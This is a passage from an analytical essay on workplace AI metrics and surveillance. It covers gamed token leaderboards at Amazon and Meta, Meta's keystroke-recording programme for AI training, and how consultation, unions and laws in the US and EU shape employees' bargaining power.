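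Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). It told staff that the ranking had succeeded in its aim of encouraging AI use, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon still had an AI-use target of more than 80%.

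Microsoft also turned against the practice. Jay Parikh, one of its executives, wrote to staff that the company was not trying to maximise tokens, and warned that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions. An engineer there who had followed the earlier signal and inflated her usage in the spring to look keen might have looked wasteful by the summer.

In LeadDev's *AI Impact Report 2026*, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% said the measure was ineffective. Managers may keep a measure they distrust because it is easy to collect and they have nothing better. They also had a reasonable purpose at first, which was to encourage staff to try AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best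 engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

Shopify built a ranking in 2025 but avoided much of the trouble. It renamed the ranking a usage dashboard so that people would not compete on it, and it cut off anyone whose spending jumped within a day until they confirmed that the spending was intentional. The head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were building, which would have been awkward for anyone with nothing to show. He found it more useful to look at who spent the most per token, because those engineers were often doing in-depth work that others could learn from.

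### More data, and the same gap

Token counts stopped being a good measure once they became a target, an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose half of a company's engineers use AI productively and half do not. Before the company ranks them, 80% of the productive users and 20% of the others have a high token count, so a manager who sees a high count can be 80% sure that the engineer is a productive user. After the company publishes a ranking, 90% of the productive users and 80% of the others have a high count. A manager who sees one can now be only 53% sure, compared with 50% for an engineer picked at random.

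Before employees had a reason to inflate them, token counts probably gave employers extra information about effort, as Holmström's informativeness principle requires. But token use is an unusual thing to reward because it is an input the employer pays for, like a salesperson's travel expenses.

Meta's existing data could have exposed the gaming. Engineers could look at one another's prompts, and the waste at the top of the ranking was obvious to anyone who did. But someone had to spend time reading the prompts and know enough about the work to distinguish a bold experiment from a pointless one. Thawar could do this for the few heaviest users at Shopify, but nobody could do it by hand for 85,000 people. Even someone who reads the prompts sometimes can't tell. Manu Narayan, GitLab's chief information officer, told LeadDev that it is hard to know whether someone who sends an AI a lot of material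 is gaming the system or needs it.

A language model could read all the prompts. It would probably catch engineers who ask about documented features, because it could compare their questions with the documentation. It would have more trouble identifying a prototype that nobody intends to use, because many honest prototypes are also discarded and only the engineer knows what she intended. If engineers learned how the model judged them, they could also have their agents write convincing reasons for the waste. Having a model read the prompts would therefore narrow the gap more than better counting did, but would not close it.

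Other companies may turn to measures of results. LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down* reports that Amazon is moving to "normalised deployments", a measure based on the software its teams release. Releases are closer to what a company wants than tokens are, but engineers can split one release into three. Jain, the founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that companies should pair every measure of activity with one of quality, such as how often a change causes a failure and how often colleagues have to rewrite it. He also wanted companies to measure the whole system instead of individuals. That would limit gaming, but a team's failure rate is of little use in deciding which engineer deserves a raise.

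In the wage models, private knowledge gives employees an information rent, but the engineers who burned tokens gained little from what they knew. The Microsoft engineer worked more slowly, worried about losing the job and ended up with a score that looked normal. The money spent on the tokens went to the companies that sell AI. An employee who knows far more about her work than her manager does may still be in a weak bargaining position if she fears the score and cannot contest it.

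The employer may also know things the worker does not. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over layoffs that began in May. They allege that Meta used token dashboards, keystroke data and algorithmic rankings to choose whom to dismiss, and that this disadvantaged people who had taken medical or family leave, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. For example, if two engineers each use 700 million tokens in every month they work, but one is on leave for three months out of six, that engineer's total is half the other's. An employer that knows about the leave can easily correct for it.

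Meta replied that people had made all the decisions, and denied basing layoffs or performance reviews on AI usage. Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals for the time being, noting that the employees had not been "in the rooms where it happened". Their lawyers said that Meta held nearly all the relevant information, as Wiessner reported in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick was still not persuaded that the employees were likely to win, according to Miller (2026) in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. His doubts concerned the evidence, so the court has not yet decided whether the dashboards played any part.

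### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

A long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that the token ranking might have had another purpose, because more AI use would leave more records of real work that Meta could use to train its next coding model. The engineer was guessing and admitted that nobody had said this openly. But within weeks, Meta announced that it would record its staff for this kind of purpose.

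On 20 April 2026 Bosworth wrote to employees that Meta would collect more internal data. He described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct, review and improve them. The next day a research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on an internal channel. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers, and take occasional screenshots. According to the memo, the data would help AI models with things they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess performance, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

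Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that when an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that this was not possible on a company laptop. The article added that Meta could not run the software in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Staff understandably connected the two announcements, although Meta did not.

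Staff worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration papers and card details, and that the data would help build their replacements. They also complained that the software drained their laptop batteries and used up their home internet allowance. In May, Reuters reported that it collected more data than Meta had first described and stored it unencrypted.

On 2 June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI unit, told staff that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption (Paul 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). By then a petition against MCI had more than 1,500 signatures (Toohey 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The organisers thought the pauses were not enough and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

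Meta paused the recording because of a security failure. On 18 June someone found that employees across the company could access the collected data, and a first attempt to fix the flaw failed, according to Outlook Business. An employee filed a high-priority incident report. The exposed material included private conversations, full prompts and data about people's performance, according to internal documents reported by MyJoyOnline. On 22 June Meta said it was pausing the programme while it investigated, and that it had no sign that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

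By mid-September MCI was still suspended, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reports that Meta called this a suspension rather than a cancellation, and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data it had collected.

The protest won the pauses and the exemptions, and it probably made the security failure harder for Meta to ignore. The signatures represent about 2% of Meta's global staff, but a larger share of its US staff, the employees it recorded. The order of events suggests that the security flaw is more likely than the petition to have caused the halt. But the later offer to make MCI optional went well beyond repairing the flaw, and it addressed the complaint that Bosworth had dismissed in April.

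### What the recordings could do to pay

Meta promised to keep the recordings out of performance reviews. Even if it never scored anyone, the recordings could still affect bargaining by improving the company's fallback position.

Meta does not pay engineers to choose from menus, but that skill matters if it is the one thing that stops an agent from finishing a job. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time completes the whole task about 60% of the time, so a person has to stand by. If recordings of ordinary clicking raise the rate to 99% a step, the agent completes about 90% of tasks. Bosworth also had the more ambitious aim of letting agents see where people had needed to step in, which is where engineers use their judgement, so that the agents would do better next time.

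Take an invented engineer, with amounts in thousands of dollars a year and β again at 0.5.

| | Output y | Outside option o | Fallback f | Pay w | Employer keeps y − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recordings | 500 | 300 | 100 | 350 | 150 |
| Agents can do more of the job without her | 500 | 300 | 160 | 320 | 180 |
| Agents also make her more productive | 540 | 300 | 160 | 340 | 200 |
| Agents at rival firms improve too | 540 | 270 | 160 | 325 | 215 |

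An engineer at a single firm is most likely to overlook the last row. A company can build recorded know-how into a product and sell it. Platformer noted in the same week that Anthropic had agreed with the law firm Freshfields to build specialised legal tools that could later be sold to rival firms. If such tools contain some of what Freshfields' lawyers know, competitors may need those lawyers a little less.

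American copyright law generally gives an employer the code its staff write as part of their jobs, so the engineers could not have sold that code. An engineer has a stronger claim to a recording of how she works, because she had much of the skill it captures before she arrived and will take it with her when she leaves. But even if the law gave her the recording, she could not sell it for much.

Suppose the firm in the third row employs 10,000 such engineers. It gains $50,000 a year from each, or $500 million in total. Much of their work is similar, so recording more people adds little after the first few hundred. Assume the value of the recordings is proportional to n/(n + 100), where n is the number of people recorded.

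| Engineers who refuse | Firm's loss a year | Loss per engineer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $495 | $495 |
| 200 | $101,000 | $505 |
| 5,000 | $4.9 million | $980 |
| 9,900 | $247.5 million | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 million | $50,000 |

One engineer can ask for at most $495, because the firm would rather do without her recording than pay more. Yet her pay falls by $10,000 once the firm has trained on everyone else's recordings. If the firm offers each engineer $400, each does better to accept, since refusing would not protect her pay. They all accept, the firm spends $4 million to gain $500 million, and each engineer ends up $9,600 worse off. Cullen and colleagues found this problem with giving each worker the right to sell her own data. Refusing as a group helps only if nearly everyone refuses. In this example, the firm would lose only 1% of the value if half the staff refused.

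These figures depend on how alike the engineers' work is. The only person who understands the billing system could charge a lot for a recording of how she repairs it. Individual ownership rights would therefore mostly help the people with the rarest knowledge, who already have the most bargaining power. A joint right would let all 10,000 bargain over the whole $500 million. Even then, the firm could turn to outsiders, so staff could ask no more than contractors would charge. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which built its business on collecting this kind of data from contractors.

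Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the ceiling might be fairly high for his own staff. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that he defended MCI at an internal meeting by saying that AI models "learn by watching really smart people do things". If he is right, recordings of ordinary contractors would be a poor replacement for recordings of Meta's staff.

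Engineers have more leverage when the employer needs their active help. Meta moved roughly 6,500 staff into AI-training work in the spring, which they called "the draft", and some complained of mind-numbing tasks or of automating their own jobs. In June Meta told them it would leave the choice to each person, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). People who resent writing training examples can write bad ones, or quit. Software that records them doing their usual work removes most of that leverage, because they can spoil the recording only by doing the job badly. Workers in Cullen and colleagues' model can hide what they know, but an engineer whose screen is recorded can hide her knowledge only by not using it, which may hurt her performance review.

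MCI recorded Meta's American staff but not its European staff, which made it almost a natural experiment on how such recordings affect pay. But it ran for only about two months, during which Meta laid off a tenth of its workforce, and any difference in raises would have had more to do with the layoffs than with the recordings.

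## Whether consultation, unions and protest change the outcome

Meta's staff won pauses and exemptions from the recording software only after it was running on their computers. A union or works council can sometimes step in earlier, while a firm is still choosing or designing a tool. How much this helps depends largely on whether the firm must inform employees about the tool, consult them or get their agreement.

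### Telling, asking and needing agreement

The insurance company in the earlier example used software that gave analysts 60 points for active hours and 40 for finished documents. Suppose the company plans to use the score to set raises for 200 analysts.

If the company only has to inform employees, it sends them the scoring formula and a start date. An analyst who learns that calls on her own phone earn no points can make them through the company's system instead, but she cannot change the formula.

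If the company has to consult the analysts or their representatives, it can still ignore their comments. Someone might explain that the formula penalises people who help new colleagues, which the company probably did not intend and may correct. It will be less willing to stop using scores to set raises, because it bought the software to do that.

If the company needs the representatives' agreement, it cannot switch the software on until they accept it, so they can hold out for changes that cost the company money or for something in return. In the table, amounts are in thousands a year, and the cost to staff covers smaller raises and extra strain.

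| The company has to | Design it chooses | Gain from the software | Cost to staff | Paid to staff | Company's net gain | Staff's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Original formula | 400 | 300 | 0 | 400 | −300 |
| Consult | Helping colleagues counts | 420 | 240 | 0 | 420 | −240 |
| Get agreement | Scores for coaching only | 350 | 100 | 225 | 125 | 125 |

Consultation leaves both sides better off than information alone, because the analysts know something about their work that the company does not. But the analysts would still prefer to have no software. The coaching-only design would cost the company 70 a year, so the company would not choose it voluntarily. It accepts that design only because the alternative is no software at all, and the two sides then split the joint gain of 250 equally. Compensation can also take forms other than money. For example, Deutsche Telekom's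 works council allowed more monitoring in return for job security.

### The experiment in three German firms

The most cited evidence for consultation is a laboratory experiment that the OECD published in July 2025, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). Employees of three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways meant to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design such a system and agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs.

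The experiment's result rests on participants' judgements of what the agreed design would do, so Aloisi and De Stefano slightly overstate it when they say consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Nobody ran the design on a real production line and measured output for a year, so another firm cannot use the experiment to predict how large a gain to expect. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in other industries and countries.

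It is also unclear whether consultation produced the agreement. German works councils can refuse their consent to technology that monitors staff, and everyone involved presumably knew this. A manager at an American software company with no works council might have listened less carefully. The experiment shows that a design can be acceptable to both sides, which employers and unions sometimes doubt, but not that employers would choose that design if they only had to consult.

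Surveys also leave it unclear whether consultation improves outcomes for workers. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which covers manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that consultation was associated with better outcomes, but firms that consult may be better employers in other ways. It also matters whom they consult. In the OECD's later survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

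### Asking too late, or too often

Aloisi and De Stefano object to consultation mostly because it comes too late. An employer that tells staff about a system shortly before installing it has usually already signed a contract with the supplier. A change to the scoring formula that would have cost little at the design stage may then mean paying the supplier for a special version. They therefore want collective bargaining to cover whether to introduce a system as well as how it works.

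German data suggest that late involvement is common even where employees have strong rights. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed managers in 2025 at 440 firms with works councils and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Fifty-three percent of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it. About half reported cooperative relations with management. The rest had to fight repeatedly even for rights the law guaranteed them, and often clashed with management over the length of trials and the use of performance data.

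The number of firms with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the firms that took part in both years, it rose from 2 to 12. But councils' involvement in introducing technology did not change significantly. Many councils also lacked the knowledge to take a larger role. Only 37% of council members at firms using AI said management had told them enough to understand it, and 51% of councils had done nothing to build their own expertise. A council that does not understand a scoring formula can reject the software but would struggle to propose better weights.

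Employers object that bargaining over each tool slows useful change. Many American employers regard the choice of workplace technology as management's to make, according to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog's *Automated Discipline*. In Heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski accepts that consulting works councils can occasionally slow the introduction of a system, but he considers the time well spent. Stettes (2024), of the employer-funded German Economic Institute, is less optimistic. Among German firms that reorganised work as part of digital or environmental change, 56% reported conflicts over it, and works councils could ease these conflicts only under certain conditions.

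In the insurance example, the effect of delay depends on how long the company keeps the software. Suppose reaching agreement takes six months, during which the company cannot use the software, while consultation takes almost no time. Over four years, the two sides' combined gain is 875 with agreement (3.5 years at 250) and 720 with consultation (four years at 180). If the company replaces the software after one year, the gain is 125 with agreement and 180 with consultation. The break-even point is about 21 months. Employers therefore have a stronger case for consultation when tools change quickly, as AI tools do.

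The company would have another reason to object besides delay, because even if the representatives agreed on the first day, it would gain 125 a year instead of 420. An employer that mainly wants to avoid sharing the gains can cite a real cost of delay as a respectable argument.

The two sides could reduce the delay by bargaining over how software is used instead of over each product. A rule that no individual score may determine a raise would apply to next year's software as well as this year's, and the two sides would need to talk again only if the employer wanted an exception. Some German firms already have agreements on general procedures for introducing technology. Among the firms in both of Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's surveys, 29 had such an agreement both times.

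### Representation and the amount of monitoring

In *Contested Transparency*, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance, based on 2019 data from more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. This is the opposite of what we would expect if employee representatives mainly blocked technology.

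Larger firms tend to have both employee representatives and monitoring, so Burdin and colleagues also compared firms near the legal size thresholds at which employees in many countries gain the right to a representative body. If the threshold is 50 employees, firms with 48 and 52 are probably alike in most ways, except that the larger one is more likely to have representatives. Near such thresholds, representation still increased the use of monitoring. This is better evidence than the correlations between unions and algorithmic management in other European surveys.

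Burdin and colleagues explain the result with a model in which monitoring raises effort by making the threat of dismissal more credible, but lowers it by making people resent their employer and care less about the work. Representatives weaken the threat by limiting the use of the data for punishment, and they reduce the resentment by reassuring staff. If the resentment matters more to the employer than the threat, the employer will invest in more monitoring when it has to deal with representatives.

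This counters the charge of obstruction, but it may not comfort people who wanted less surveillance. They would be monitored more, though they would be less likely to lose their jobs because of it. Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage model suggests that this protection could also keep wages higher. In the earlier example, the wage fell from 90 to 60 when every employer installed the software. If agreements across the profession stopped employers from acting on half of the shirking it caught, the wage would fall only to 70, before accounting for any change in hiring.

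### Clauses in American union contracts

American employees have no works councils, so those with a formal say mostly get it from a union contract. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory for the Berkeley Labor Center, collects provisions on technology from more than 175 agreements, out of over 500 reviewed. They include rights and protections for workers, rules for introducing technology, and joint bodies to oversee it. Kresge presents the inventory as information about what unions have won, not as model wording. Equitable Growth notes that it includes nurses' contracts that require notice of monitoring and automated management tools and limit their use.

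AFSCME, a large union of public employees, includes sample clauses on electronic monitoring in its training material *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026). Under these clauses, an employer must independently verify any automated inference and may not use it as "the sole basis for discipline". Only people with a legitimate operational need may see monitoring data. The employer may not introduce, expand or modify electronic monitoring without prior notice and bargaining.

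The protection a clause gives depends heavily on small differences in wording. A clause on discipline would help the insurance analyst if her score of 73 led to a warning, because her manager would have to find out about the phone calls first. It would not help if the score only reduced her raise, since employers do not usually treat a small raise as discipline. For nurses, "modify" may be the most useful word, because a clause that covers only new tools would not apply if a hospital lowered the acuity weights in software it had used for years. Bargaining also does not guarantee agreement, and an American employer can often impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock.

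The best evidence on how many workers have contract clauses on automated management or surveillance is Equitable Growth's survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025. In that survey, 38% said their contract had at least one such clause, usually only one or two. The most common clause required notice (23%), and the next most common required an explanation of how the employer would use the data (18%). A right to correct the data was reported by 12%.

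Another 42% did not know whether their contract had such a clause. If the members who reported one were right, the true share is between 38% and 80%. About a tenth of American employees are union members, so only about 4% of all employees could knowingly rely on such a clause.

The results for professionals are mixed. Members in finance, information and professional services reported clauses more often than those in education or retail, but the finance figure is based on only 23 people. Members with less formal education were more likely to report a clause. In the nine industries that Equitable Growth could compare, clauses were no more common where workers reported the most monitoring, and may have been slightly less common.

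Clauses were about seven percentage points more common where a union had prepared to strike during its last negotiations, and also where it had invited members to the talks. Pressure may work, or unions with active members may be better at telling them what is in the contract. Clauses appeared in 51% of contracts from 2021 or earlier and 36% of those from 2024 or 2025, so coverage was not obviously growing. That may since have changed. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported in April that unions in contract talks were prioritising limits on surveillance and on mass layoffs linked to AI.

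Very little is known about enforcement. A union normally enforces a contract through a grievance procedure that may end in arbitration, but someone first has to notice that the employer has broken a rule. A nurse can see that her shift is short-staffed, but an analyst may not notice if her employer adds chat messages to her score without telling her, and if she is among the 42%, she would not know that she could object. No one appears to have counted how many grievances over monitoring American unions file, or how many of them change a score, a raise or a dismissal.

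### Organising that monitoring stops or starts

Employees often have to organise before they can bargain, and monitoring may frighten them out of it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much collective action can depend on a few people. Suppose ten engineers are thinking about joining a union group. One will join alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who will join only after the other nine. All ten end up joining. But if the company first installs software that can read staff messages, and this makes the engineer who needed one companion want two, only the first engineer will join.

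Surveys of union organisers miss groups like this one because they count only campaigns that reached an election. Cases in which a professional's monitoring data led to retaliation for organising are hard to find. The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs concerns people who took leave, but it may still make engineers wonder what else their data could reveal.

Some people leave instead of complaining, or in Hirschman's terms, choose exit over voice. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports a union body's account of a young woman whose employer required her to stay on a video call throughout every working day. She found it intimidating and quit without another job to go to, so her colleagues lost someone who might have objected alongside them.

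Researchers could estimate how many employees avoid mentioning pay or unions on work systems without asking anyone to admit it. They could show half of a sample four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk this week", and ask only how many are true. The other half would see the same four plus "I have avoided mentioning pay or a union on a work system". If the first group answers 1.9 on average and the second 2.2, about 30% of people have done this. Comparing this share before and after some offices install monitoring would help show whether the software makes people avoid these subjects.

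Monitoring can also push people to act collectively. When a tool angers everyone at once, each person is more willing to join a protest, and a petition shows them how many others have already joined, as happened at Meta. The pharmacist Lannie Duong and HCA's nurses also turned to collective action, although many of the nurses already had a union.

Monitoring seems to be one of several grievances among technology staff who are new to unions. Belasco's *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (2026) describes how IT workers at the University of California organised this year. The account starts with layoffs and AI "used in dubious ways". KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) names AI and immigration enforcement as new reasons for white-collar staff in Silicon Valley to unionise. One organiser it profiles, a product manager at Google, became active because of the use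 of his company's technology in the war in Gaza.

In September, Meta gave the British union Prospect access to all its UK employees and agreed to tell them they have the right to join, as Collins (2026) reported in *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline*. British law is a likelier cause than the revolt over recording, because Meta acted shortly before a legal deadline and the recording software ran on the computers of its American staff.

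Current evidence suggests that a monitoring tool can provoke a protest, sometimes a successful one, but it has not clearly been enough to start a lasting union among professionals. Monitoring may also deter more organizing than it appears to, because the news covers protests but not the conversations that workers never had.

### How to tell influence from ritual

Whether employees feel heard is a poor test of whether consultation changes the outcome. In Equitable Growth's survey, members whose contracts required notice of monitoring were more likely to feel they had a say over technology at work. Members whose contracts limited the data an employer could collect were not, although only the data limit restricts the employer. Evidently, some people feel they have influence when they receive information. Others do not, and about a quarter of all members understood how the tools affected their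 jobs but said they had no meaningful input.

Researchers would learn more by comparing the tool an employer first proposed with the one it installed. They could list every change employees asked for, whether the employer accepted it, what it cost, and when the employer signed the supplier's contract. If employers accepted only changes that also saved them money, consultation passed on useful knowledge but gave staff no power. Accepting a costly change, or abandoning a tool, is much stronger evidence of influence. The list would have to include proposals that employers withdrew before buying anything, because a strong works council may have most of its influence at that stage.

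A large experiment would also be feasible. Brahm et al. (2026), in *Collaboration Workplace Practice Adoption and Performance*, ran one on workplace safety with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. Encouraging managers and workers to collaborate increased safety training and made accidents fewer and less severe, without firms hiring more people. The effects were stronger where managers knew about safety and where few workers left. Accidents hurt both sides, so collaboration may be easier on safety than on a score that affects pay.

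A company with several dozen offices could adapt the method when it introduces a scoring tool. It would inform staff in a third of the offices, consult them in another third, and require the agreement of elected representatives in the rest. Over the next two years, researchers would track raises, disciplinary cases, resignations, output and any delay in introducing the tool. If staff in the consulted offices did as well as those in offices with a veto, employers could fairly argue that bargaining over each tool is unnecessary. If they did no better than staff who were only informed, the result would give Aloisi and De Stefano's argument the evidence it currently lacks.

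## What the law lets employees know, contest and negotiate

How much say employees have over a scoring tool depends largely on where they work. A German works council can usually block monitoring software until it has settled the terms with the employer. In most American states, an analyst without a union has no right even to be told that their employer uses such software. Legislators in Europe and a few American states have been adding intermediate rights, such as the right to see one's data or to have a person check a score. Each of these rights helps with a different part of an employee's bargaining position.

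### Knowing that a system exists

Notice mainly helps employees voice objections, since they cannot object to a score they have never heard of. It also lets them adapt to the score. It does little to weaken the employer's fallback of replacing an employee, because a replacement can learn just as much from the employee's records when the employee knows about them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required employers since 2018 to tell staff which personal data they collect and why. Yet only about half of the monitored workers in AIM-WORK said their employer had explicitly told them. Some employers presumably break the rule, and others comply by including a paragraph in a long privacy notice that few people read.

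The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that evaluates staff or helps to decide on promotion and dismissal. Before using such a system, an employer will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives, and put a trained person in charge of overseeing it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The human-oversight duty will now apply from December 2027, according to Pannini and Benassi's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act will still not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. The insurance company's scoring formula is plain arithmetic, so the Act probably would not cover it, even though it decides raises.

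No U.S. federal law requires private employers to tell employees that software scores them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and business use let most employers read work email. Several states and New York City have adopted their own rules, some of which have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | What employees get | Status in early December 2026 |
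|---|---|---|
| New York State monitoring law | Written notice, on hiring, of phone, email and internet monitoring | In force since 2022 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Notice and a bias audit for tools used in hiring and promotion | Enforced since 2023 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Notice of AI use in decisions such as promotion and dismissal, and a ban on discriminatory use | In force since January 2026 |
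| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, an explanation and some rights to opt out, including for decisions on pay | Employers must comply from January 2027 |
| California AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | From January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | A human check, notice and a description of one's data in cases of discipline or dismissal | From July 2027 |

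Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions, including those about employment. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to rework it when he signed it, and they later delayed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what employees there can demand. In New Jersey, the union-backed campaign FAIR Act NJ is pressing for a bill on AI discrimination and off-duty surveillance.

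In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required advance notice of a wider range of tools and regulated the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools, according to HR Dive. SB 947, which he signed on 30 September 2026, requires notice only after an employer has used a system against someone. By then it is too late for her to change how she works or for colleagues to object to the system's design.

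### Seeing the data and the rule behind a score

An employee who is rated too low needs to know why. The GDPR lets her ask for a copy of her data and, if software alone made a decision that significantly affects her, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of which data the check had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method would be telling her how different data would have changed the result.

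For the insurance analyst, such an account might show that two more finished documents would have raised her score from 73 to about 87, above the 80 she needed for the higher raise. She could then argue that the formula undervalues her phone calls. She could also split one document into three to raise her score, so the employer's worry about gaming is reasonable. An employer can claim that its formula is a trade secret, in which case a court or regulator has to weigh the employer's interest in secrecy against the employee's interest in knowing how she was scored.

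The right to an explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone. This leaves a large gap, because a manager usually signs off a professional's raise. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A manager who always gives the suggested raise might therefore fall within the rule, but an employee would struggle to prove this without seeing her colleagues' scores.

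American unions can ask for information that employees cannot get individually, because an employer must give a union what it needs to bargain. The Supreme Court limited this right in 1979, in a case over a union's request for Detroit Edison's aptitude tests and answer sheets. The court did not require the company to give them directly to the union, because the tests would lose their value if they leaked, and it let the company require employees' consent before releasing their scores. An employer could similarly argue that a scoring formula would lose its value if it leaked.

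### Having a person check the decision

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told federal labour officials that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without supervisors' input, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog essay on California's new law. Amazon said supervisors could override the process. Between August 2017 and September 2018 it dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse, which had around 2,500. Supervisors could intervene, but it is harder to know how often they did and what evidence they used.

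SB 947 is meant to address this by requiring corroboration. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a reviewer compare the output with supporting information, such as the employee's work or colleagues' assessments, and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it. Like a union clause on discipline, this could help the analyst if her low score led to a warning, but not if it only reduced her raise. Even a warning might stand if the only other evidence were her manager's appraisal, written after he had seen the score.

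The penalty for breaking the law is at most $500 per violation, and only the state can enforce it. "Workers can't sue," said Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco quoted by SmarterArticles. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

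Penalties under European law can be much larger. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to an explanation cover only decisions that software makes alone, so an employer can often avoid them by giving a manager a real say in the decision.

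Even modest review may help employees. Pannini and Benassi studied British call centres in telecoms and finance, where 81.3% of the workers surveyed faced constant voice recording, usually with software that analyses sentiment. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge a score and managers could correct mistakes. That finding is about attitudes, not pay, but correcting a score could be worth a lot when so much pay depends on it. Human review is most useful to people with an unusually good case, such as an underrated analyst, but it does nothing for a department whose members are all scored accurately and paid less as a result.

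### Data the employer may not collect

Bans, by contrast, stop the employer from learning certain things. In theory, they protect both the employee's private knowledge and her scarcity.

Most existing bans concern emotion recognition and biometric data. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. California's AB 1883 is similar. Since 2008, Illinois has required written consent for collecting fingerprints and face scans, and it lets people sue over violations. But its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the law did not protect nurses whose hospitals scanned their fingerprints at medicine cabinets, because the scans were part of health care operations.

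Unlike these laws, the GDPR can stop an employer from recording how an engineer fixes a bug, because it requires employers to have a lawful purpose and to collect no more than they need. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for software that marked staff as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots. The regulator noted that staff might be in meetings or on the phone during those periods, as the analyst was. Privacy law also helped to keep Meta's recording software off European computers. These limits on recording may be the GDPR's most valuable effect for professionals, because they restrict how far the employer can improve its fallback. But the GDPR protects know-how only incidentally, so a firm that collected the same records lawfully, with less personal detail, could still train an AI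 system on them.

Some bans protect organising. SB 947 forbids employers from using automated systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. Breaches are hard to detect, since an engineer left out of a promotion round is unlikely to know that a program had marked her as a probable union member.

### What a courier gets and an engineer does not

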